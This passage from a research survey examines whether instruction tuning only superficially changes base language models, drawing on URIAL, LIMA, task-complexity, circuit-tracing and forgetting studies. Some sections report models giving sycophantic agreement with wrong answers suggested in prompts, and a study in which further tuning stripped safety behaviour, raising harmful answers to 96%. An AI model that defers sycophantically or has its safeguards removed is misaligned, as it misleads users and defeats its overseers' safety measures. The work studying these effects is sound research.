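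The base model has an advantage in this test because it always continues an answer that the tuned model has already begun. A few tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the remaining moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from a prompt, which they called URIAL. It is a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing general directions for an assistant and three worked examples in a polished style. OpenAI's models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for its chat version. With URIAL, Mistral 7B scored higher than its official instruct version (4.63 to 4.44), and Llama 2 70B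 scored higher than its chat version (4.74 to 4.67). Lin and colleagues still think that coding, maths and agent tasks may need tuning.

URIAL did less well on another benchmark, MT-Bench, which scores a first answer and then a reply to a follow-up request, each out of 10. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 70B with URIAL got 7.71 and 5.09, while the official instruct model got 8.96 and 8.51. Instruct models also scored higher in most of the other pairs. Some of the weakness on follow-ups arises because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. With two-turn examples, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 of its instruct version.

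Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success comes from how the model's tokens are chosen. Lin and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. Under those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

The official instruct models have had other training besides instruction tuning, so the fairest comparison of prompting and tuning gives both the same examples. When Zhao and colleagues did this with high-quality data, the two methods were nearly equal on first answers, but tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

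### Tuning without the instructions

Hewitt and colleagues asked which parts of the training data a model needs. They replaced every instruction in the LIMA examples, including the 30 dialogues, with an empty string, so the model could learn what good answers look like but not which requests they answer. In other runs, they kept the instructions but trained on only one kind of task.

The table shows how often each model's answer beat that of a copy tuned on the full LIMA pairs, according to a language-model judge that corrects for length. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

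| Tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone came close to ordinary instruction tuning, which suggests that base models already link instructions to suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability of an instruction's real answer with that of an answer to a different instruction. Base Llama 2 gave the real answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. The base model doesn't produce such answers on its own because it gives other kinds of text an even higher probability. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompts. Mistral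 7B v0.2 scored 6.94 when shown only the answers from URIAL's examples, 6.99 when shown the full pairs, and 5.90 when shown only the questions.

Models tuned on a single task could still answer unrelated questions, except when the task was chess. A model tuned on 571 poems wrote ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The maths-tuned model also answered most questions normally, but it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, the format used for final answers in its training data. The chess-tuned model replied to almost everything with a chess game.

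Hewitt and colleagues even got some instruction following without any training. They multiplied base Llama 2's token probabilities by those from three hand-written rules, which gradually raise the chance of ending the response, penalise repetition, and make 15 words or symbols more or less likely. The resulting model won 24.4% of comparisons, and dropping any one rule cut that to between 10% and 16%. The experiment shows that a small change can produce recognisable answers, but a model that loses three comparisons out of four is still far from a well-tuned one.

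### Where more data keeps helping

All of these studies except the one on 13 parameters rely mainly on judgments of chat answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that relying on such judgments favours the hypothesis. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on one task at a time, with increasing amounts of data. The tasks included maths, coding and questions that require chaining two facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), with b fitted to each curve. If b were 4, for example, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. The power law held across the range they tested, up to 7,500 examples for maths, though it can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

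They also tuned two copies of Llama 3 8B, one on 1,000 examples from LIMA's data and the other on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same test problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24%. A model can evidently get a higher preference score while being worse at maths, so the high ratings for LIMA and URIAL are poor evidence about such skills.

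To check whether the model was learning to reason or only learning the format of a solution, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort its wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew, so format can't explain the later gains. They also report that reasoning errors tracked the total number of mistakes almost perfectly, but this adds little, because a wrong answer to a maths problem nearly always contains a wrong step. They acknowledge that better reasoning could still mean better use of an ability the model already had.

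In their last experiment, they collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ends and tuned two copies of the model on them. One was the plain base model, and the other they had first tuned on two-step questions. They then asked questions that needed one step beyond the news, such as who the father of the artist with 2023's most-streamed song on Spotify is. The base copy got 37% right and the other copy 55%. But before tuning on the news, the two had scored 12% and 27%, so the gains were almost the same size. The advantage was clearer when the researchers put the news in the prompt instead, where the base copy gained 22 points and the other 44. Tuning on two-step questions first seems to have helped the model use facts in its prompt more than it helped it learn new facts through tuning.

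### Training only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's last step uses a single matrix to convert its internal state into a score for each possible token. They froze everything before that step and trained only the matrix to minimize the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and the chat model's. They call whatever this can reproduce "superficial knowledge", since it affects the choice of words without changing the earlier processing.

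| Test | Model | Base | Output layer only | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | Llama 2 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | Llama 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer accounted for all of the improvement in safety and on a test of toxic language, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness, and 58% of the improvement in maths. In one maths example, the modified base model copied the chat model's orderly layout and calculated the three subtotals of a bakery bill correctly, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

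Safety was also easy to remove and restore. Further tuning raised the 7B chat model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%. Chen and colleagues then attached a similar small module they had extracted from the original chat model. This lowered the rate to 8% and reduced MMLU accuracy by only one point.

The method's boundary between superficial and deep changes is rather arbitrary. Training the output matrix counts as superficial, even though that matrix has about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B, while a much smaller change in an earlier layer would count as deep. The chat models had also been through reinforcement learning, so the percentages describe alignment as a whole, not just instruction tuning.

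### Measuring adaptation in bits

These experiments use different units: examples, parameters and words in a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) converts all three into the length of a computer program.

A task T, in their definition, is a set of possible inputs, the probability of each one and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are maths problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The complexity of the task at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P whose average score reaches δ:

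C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The shortest program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program can use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length, the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score is the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks have short programs once a pre-trained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot program length against score instead of setting a cut-off for either.

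No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but any working program gives an upper limit on the shortest one's length, so the researchers built many and kept the shortest. Each is a Python script with a file of data or weights, and standard software libraries don't count toward its length.

- **Data:** The program contains some training examples and tunes the model on them before answering. The model itself compresses the examples, so text that it finds predictable takes few bits. A passage to which it assigns a probability of 0.01, for instance, takes about 6.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100.
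- **Adapters:** The program contains the trained weights of a LoRA, at 16 bits per number. A variant also learns how many numbers to use and how precisely to store them.
- **Prompts:** The program contains a compressed prompt, either worked examples alone or examples with an explanation of the task, as in URIAL.

Prompts mostly gave the best results among the shortest programs, data among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest. The models were SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, usually taken after the first stage of pre-training and before mid-training. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For comparison, a rank-8 LoRA on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up 131 kilobytes. In English-to-French translation,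 a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Following checkable constraints took longer programs, and all three models reached their best IFEval scores at a little over 1.25 megabytes.

This partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can reach a high score even if the last few points need far more information, so the two findings conflict only if the hypothesis is that a few examples will bring a model to its maximum. SmolLM3's GSM8K score, for example, levelled off only at a program length of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all the model's weights.

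Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The best program they found for a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K, against 67.6% for the pre-trained model. The pre-trained model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. For the post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training also raised the best achievable score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3. On this account, pre-training makes good performance possible, and post-training reduces the number of bits needed to reach it. But both models' post-training included data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect, and Olmo 3's included reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning.

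Program length also doesn't measure the data or computing used to find the program. For an adapter trained on all 395,000 maths examples in the study, only the adapter's size counts.

### A small change that suffices and a large one that happens

Together, these experiments are good evidence that a capable base model needs little added information to answer requests well and to do much better on some reasoning tests. They don't show that an ordinary tuning run, which might use a million examples and can change every weight, makes only a small change to the model. Task complexity is a minimum over all possible programs, and ordinary training doesn't search for that minimum. In Morris and colleagues' second group of experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91.8% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 91.7% with all 7.6 billion. These scores don't show what else the larger update changed, which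 would require testing other skills or examining the network's internal circuits.

Lin and colleagues cite cases in which tuning did more than set a style. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on Super-NaturalInstructions cut its score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, from 36.9 to 2.8. Many answers in that dataset are one word long, so the model may have stopped writing out its reasoning even though it still could. Lin and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B whether Facebook had changed its corporate name. The base model, prompted with URIAL, gave the new name, Meta, while the official instruct model answered that the name had not changed.

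## Comparisons of the internals of base and tuned models

Two models can reach the same score in different ways, so some researchers study how tuning changes the network's internals. The models in this section are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, whose thousands of units (neurons) process each token separately. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 1,024 heads spread over 32 layers. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but each part's outputs, called activations, depend on the text.

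### Three methods

The simplest method compares activations layer by layer. Raw activations are hard to compare between models, which might store the same information in a different order or with the signs reversed. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, instead feed 2,048 texts to both models and find, for each text, the ten others with the most similar activations at a given layer in each model. If seven of the ten texts are the same for both models, the similarity for that text is 0.7. Random lists would score about 0.005.

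Another method traces which parts of the model cause an answer. Researchers choose two competing answers and take the difference between the model's scores for them. They estimate how much a small change to each head, or to each connection between parts, would alter that difference. The highest-ranked heads or connections form a candidate circuit. To compare circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of ten heads each, with eight in common, score 8/12, or 0.67.

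These estimates are approximate, so researchers check them by removing or swapping parts of the model. They might set a head's output to zero or to its average (ablation), or replace it with the output from a different prompt or model (patching). They can also copy weights from one model to the other.

### Where the changes are

Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruct version. On ordinary web text, the two models had similar nearest neighbours at all matching layers. On prompts from IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable constraints, the similarity was much lower in the later layers. This change in activations, often called representational drift, doesn't show whether the model lost a skill. Agreement on web text is also fairly weak evidence that two models are closely related, since unrelated models often agree too. For one news text, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B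 and a layer of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten nearest neighbours.

An earlier paper, *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), seems to point to different layers. According to *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026), it found that tuning led attention heads to capture more relationships involving the instruction's verb and rotated feed-forward representations towards the tasks that users ask for. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes were concentrated in the lower and middle layers.

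Both results can be right, because changing the weights of an early layer affects the activations of every later layer. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. They used six IFEval constraints, such as writing without commas or entirely in capitals. For each constraint, they averaged the difference between the instruct model's activations with and without the instruction. This average is a direction that represents the instruction, much like the function vectors used in studies of sequential tuning. When they added it to the middle or later layers of base Llama 3.2 3B, the model followed the constraint more often, which suggests that the base model could already act on this signal when it was present.

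To find where the signal comes from, Sun and colleagues copied weights from the instruct model into the base model and measured how far the base model's activations moved in that direction. Neurons in early layers had the largest effect. Copying activations instead of weights pointed to attention heads in the middle layers. On the capitals task, removing a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little. Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons help create the signal, middle heads gather and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into words. On average, feed-forward weights had also changed more than attention weights.

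The six constraints are a favourable sample, because the others in IFEval gave directions too weak to use. Neurons found for one constraint usually helped most with that constraint, so tuning doesn't seem to have created a single general mechanism for following instructions. Testing every neuron exactly was too slow for routine use, and the faster approximation recovered 80% of the most important neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model.

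### A conflict between prompt and memory

Pandere and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in pre-training. They compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B. A typical prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the sentence but stops just before the sport. The model can complete it with "basketball" from the prompt or "football" from memory. They used 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, covering athletes' sports, official languages, company headquarters and capital cities.

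In a second version, the false claim comes in a longer passage with made-up evidence. One passage says that Tokyo is the capital of Russia and cites a government website and a royal palace. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt.

| Model | Terse claim, base | Terse claim, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
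| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The instruct models rejected the terse claim far more often than the base models did, although training a model to do what users ask might be expected to make it accept more of what they say. With the longer passage, the difference almost disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 12 points in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning protects against short, unsupported falsehoods but not against well-written ones. However, the longer passages also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with an explicit question, so repetition or format might explain some of the effect.

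To find the heads responsible, they scored each head by how much a small change in its output would move the model between the false answer and the remembered one. With the terse claim, the base and instruct versions shared eight of their top ten heads in Llama and nine in both Qwen and Gemma. With the passage, they shared eight in Llama, ten in Qwen and eight in Gemma. Some heads mainly promote the answer in the prompt (context heads) and others the answer in memory (memory heads). Only two or three heads in each family switched roles after tuning.

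The connections between parts were less stable. Llama's two versions shared 38 of their 50 most important connections, Gemma's shared 35, and Qwen's shared 28. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count a Jaccard index above 0.6 as preserved and one below 0.3 as rewired. Llama's connections scored 0.61, just enough to count as preserved, while Gemma's (0.54) and Qwen's (0.39) fell between the two thresholds.

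The best evidence that the circuit survived is that removing heads reduced false answers by similar proportions in the base and instruct models. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their averages cut the rate of false answers, relative to its starting value, by 46% in base Llama and 38% in the instruct version, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. In percentage points, the drops were larger in the base models (31 in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma) than in the instruct versions (10, 12 and 34), but the instruct models also started from much lower rates. Removing random sets of five heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect.

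This is good evidence that the same heads matter before and after tuning, but it doesn't show what tuning changed to reduce false answers. Pandere and colleagues describe the change as "gating", a slight reweighting of existing heads towards memory. Yet on their scale from −1 (pure memory head) to 1 (pure context head), the average moved by at most 0.046, while the rate of false answers fell by 41 to 50 points. They didn't swap weights or activations between the two versions, which could have helped locate the difference. They also gave the instruct models plain text without a chat template, which is not how people normally use them.

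### Sycophancy and other bias cues

Two other studies tested what happens when a prompt suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from MMLU. The study reset one attention head at a time to its output on a prompt without the suggestion, and measured how much of the shift towards the wrong answer this undid. A score of 1 would mean the whole shift was undone.

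They found early heads that carry the suggestion and later heads that retrieve an answer, whether or not the prompt contains a suggestion. The base and instruct models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The late heads had almost the same average effect in both models, about 0.12. The instruct model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

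Tuning therefore seems to have amplified the response to a suggestion without changing answer retrieval. The doubling somewhat overstates the increase, because choosing the heads that are strongest in the instruct model favours those that grew. Across all early heads, a fitted line gives an increase of about a third. The instruct model also received the questions in its chat template, while the base model received them as plain text, so the format may account for part of the difference.

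Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show that the prompt format can affect whether tuning seems to make a model easier to mislead. They used four kinds of misleading cue, including a user's guess and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. In chat format, four of six tuned models seemed more easily misled than their base versions. But most of the base models could hardly answer in that format, so they gave few correct answers that a cue could change. When both versions received plain text, tuning made four of the six models significantly less likely to follow a cue, and only OLMo 2 became more likely to (from 33% to 43%). The lower rates in plain text agree with the result for terse false claims.

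Gupta and colleagues also found that resetting eight heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B undid between 69% and 92% of the switches to a wrong answer. If tuning had built the bias into such heads, restoring the base model's weights should have removed it. But when the researchers copied back the weights that determine what these heads attend to and what they output, the tuned models followed cues almost as often as before.

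A small amount of tuning can make a base model follow misleading cues. Gupta and colleagues tuned base Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no such cues. In chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as the SFT version of Tülu 3, which was trained from the same base on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight attention heads already identified in Llama's instruct version undid 54% to 73% of the answer switches. Adding a single direction to the base model's activations at one layer also made it follow cues. However, the lightly tuned models answered only about half of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for the full SFT model.

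A head with unchanged weights can behave differently if earlier layers send it different inputs. This could explain why copying the heads' weights had so little effect. It is also consistent with the early neurons that Sun and colleagues found and with the task-complexity results, in which a few hundred bytes could bring out a skill the base model already had.

### Evidence of deeper change

A circuit may work differently in the base and tuned models even when they share its parts. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested this with anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They gave Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and their instruct versions 100 numerical questions with nine options each. They put a low or high number before each question, in a sentence about a slot machine. They ranked all the connections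 in each model and kept the top 5%.

The base and instruct circuits shared 64% to 66% of these connections, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Circuits for low and high numbers within a single model overlapped only slightly more, at 66% to 71%. To test whether the circuits worked, Owusu and colleagues kept a circuit's activations from a prompt without the number and replaced all other activations with those from the prompt with the number. With low numbers, base Qwen's own circuit preserved 92% of the difference between the two prompts, but the circuit from its instruct version preserved only 29%. In Llama's instruct version, its own circuit preserved 41% and the base model's preserved 17%. Circuits for high numbers transferred much better between base and instruct versions.

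Pandere and colleagues expect that tools for steering or pruning heads in a base model should also work on its instruct version, though they didn't test this. The anchoring results suggest that researchers should check each case, even when most parts of the two models match.

Ren and Wang argue that tuning changes how models process repeated words. They had 15 models classify nouns as living or nonliving. Each target word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between. Repetition made every base model more confident in the correct label, and the gain didn't depend on the gap. In most instruct models, the gain was smaller and shrank as the gap grew. Repetition made the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B less confident overall.

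They then removed the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted the gain, measured as the change in the log ratio of the two labels' probabilities.

| Model | All heads | Ten selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 2.05 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 5.52 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5, instruct | 2.31 | 2.14 |

Removing the heads cut the gain by about two thirds in the base models and by less than a tenth in the instruct models. This difference is the strongest evidence here against the idea that tuning only reweights existing circuits. It isn't decisive, because attention to earlier occurrences hardly predicted the gain in instruct models, so this way of choosing heads may have missed the ones that matter there. The instruct models also used chat templates, while the base models didn't. In the conflict study, by contrast,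 removing heads had nearly the same relative effect in base and instruct models.

It is therefore fair to say that tuning reuses and reweights the main attention heads in the conflict and bias-cue studies rather than rebuilding them. This description is less accurate for the connections between parts, and it may be wrong for repetition. The choice of behaviours also favours finding reuse, because researchers can trace a circuit in both the base and tuned models only if both show the behaviour. This excludes anything that tuning adds from scratch. Most tests also measure a single token or answer letter, and none covers a long answer or a whole conversation.

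### Model size and training stages

Most of the circuit comparisons used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. In the Qwen2.5 family, Ren and Wang found that the gap between base and instruct versions widened steadily as models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. If that trend is general, circuits that look preserved at 3 billion parameters could be less preserved at 70 billion.

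Most of these studies also used released instruct models, whose later training can change the same circuits. Gupta and colleagues compared Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 after DPO and at the end of reinforcement learning, and found that the effect of misleading cues had grown in 12 of 13 tests. In Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, they also ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, this swap moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

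## Comparisons of released models before and after tuning

The circuit studies cover a few behaviours, mostly in small models. Benchmark scores for released base and instruct models cover many more skills, in models with up to about 141 billion parameters, but most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of all post-training.

### Counting questions lost and gained

Average accuracy hides losses that are offset by gains elsewhere. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count questions that go from right to wrong (forgetting) separately from those that go from wrong to right (backward transfer), because, they argue, remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

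To correct both counts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of k options at random. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy a gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions right by luck. An answer goes from right to wrong by chance when the model guesses correctly before tuning and answers wrongly afterwards. The expected share of such questions is

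F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The formula for backward transfer gives the same value. They subtract it from each raw count and replace any negative result with zero.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no answers go from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%. Before tuning, the model got 20% of the questions wrong, so it probably guessed another 6.7% correctly. Multiplying 6.7% by the 30% error rate after tuning gives 2%, which leaves 8% adjusted forgetting. (The paper's text says about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.)

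Even 8% is probably too high, because the formula treats the lucky guess and the later error as unrelated. If the model had to guess on a question, it is more likely than average to still not know the answer. If it still has to guess on all of those questions, it will get three quarters of its 6.7% of lucky answers wrong. Those errors would make up 5% of the test rather than 2%, and adjusted forgetting would be 5%.

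INTELLECT-2, one of the models in the study, is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that had some further reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training hardly changed it, yet its adjusted forgetting was 1.3% and its backward transfer 1.4%. Random variation therefore seems to add no more than a point or two to each measure in a strong model, but it could add more in a weak one, which guesses more often.

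### Results by subject and size

Harmon and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder, whose base model had extra pre-training on code. They tested the models on parts of 12 public benchmarks, grouped by subject. The table gives adjusted forgetting and backward transfer as percentages of all questions.

| Subject | Qwen2.5 3B, lost | Qwen2.5 3B, gained | Qwen2.5 32B, lost | Qwen2.5 32B, gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained |
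|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 7.0 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Culture | 11.7 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 10.2 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Language | 8.7 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 | 18.9 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.1 |
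| Total | 8.5 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Tuning changed the smallest Qwen2.5's answers to individual questions more than its average score. After subtracting lucky guesses, the share of questions it answered correctly rose only from 50.2% to 52.7%, but it lost correct answers on 8.5% of the questions and gained them on 10.5%. These losses are still much smaller than those in experiments that tune a model on one task after another.

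Overall forgetting fell as Qwen2.5 models grew, from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 8.2% at 7 billion, 8.0% at 14 billion and 6.7% at 32 billion. In the knowledge group, however, it rose from 6.8% at 3 billion to 15.0% at 7 billion and 23.4% at 14 billion, then fell to 15.3% at 32 billion.

The paper contradicts itself on whether larger models also gain more. One passage says backward transfer increases with size, but the summary of the same results says it decreases. The tables mostly support the summary. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, total gains were 10.5%, 11.0%, 8.9% and 8.2%. In Qwen2.5-Coder, gains rose and then fell (7.4%, 9.3%, 8.6% and 7.6%), while forgetting dropped steadily from 13.0% to 8.4%.

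Large models have fewer wrong answers to correct, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that tuning helps them less. The 32-billion-parameter base model answered about 28% of the questions incorrectly, and its gain of 8.2 percentage points is equal to 30% of those errors. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain is equal to 21% of its errors.

The peaks in the culture and knowledge groups are weaker evidence of lost facts than their names imply. The culture group has only two tasks, both from BBH, one about sports and one about recommending films. The knowledge group includes general-knowledge questions, but also counting objects and reading short stories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks partly because they showed similar trends, which makes differences between groups look sharper. In the liberal arts group, which covers history, law, geography and other fact-heavy subjects, the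 largest Qwen2.5 lost 5.3% and gained 4.6%.

Some of the gain in mathematics may have come from writing out the working rather than from tuning. The prompts for the base models included solved examples, while those for the instruct models included only an instruction to think step by step. On MMLU, which supplies seven of the nine mathematics tests, the examples gave answers without any reasoning.

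In another part of the study, the researchers tested how much Qwen2.5-Coder base models had forgotten during their extra training on code. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given the same kind of prompt as an instruct model, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. Many of the apparent losses occurred because the models put their answers inside code.

DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B shows a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made it by tuning Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The distilled model lost 9.3% of the questions and gained 15.4%, compared with 10.8% and 11.4% for Meta's instruct version. It gained 35.0% in mathematics and lost 29.0% in culture. Supervised tuning alone can therefore produce large gains and losses, although reasoning traces are not typical instruction data.

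### Knowledge of populations

Some knowledge is about how common things are rather than single facts. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, call this observational knowledge and tested it with large US datasets on health, income, drug use and other subjects. For example, they asked a model whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the national figures. A score of 100 means the model's probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than a simple baseline such as an even split.

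One paper compared base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B on 94 tasks that combined two to five characteristics, such as age and education. In every pair, the instruct model's average was at least as good as the base model's. Scores on many individual tasks rose from zero, while scores on a few fell, mainly for the DeepSeek and Gemma models. The paper's main text describes the results more cautiously, stating that tuning made no substantial difference.

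This is only mild evidence that tuning preserves knowledge, because the models' scores had little room to fall. On these tasks, the best open models averaged 17 out of 100 when they answered the question directly and 33 when they estimated a percentage. Scores can't go below zero, so a task on which the base model scored zero could show an improvement but not a loss.

### Turning down the strength of tuning

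If post-training damages a skill, undoing part of it might bring the skill back. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, tried this with a method called partial adaptation. They subtract the base model's weights, W_B, from the instruct model's, W_I, and add only a fraction λ of the difference to the base model:

W = W_B + λ(W_I − W_B)

A λ of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the instruct model. The method needs no training, so they could test λ in steps of one eighth on 18 open models with 1 to 141 billion parameters. They measured few-shot performance on 21 datasets, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and financial text, with 1 to 20 worked examples in each prompt. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 and the score is adjusted for answer length.

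The last column shows how many percentage points of AlpacaEval win rate the best few-shot mixture lost, compared with the instruct model.

| Model | Base, few-shot | Instruct, few-shot | Best mixture, few-shot | Best λ | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
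| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.6 |

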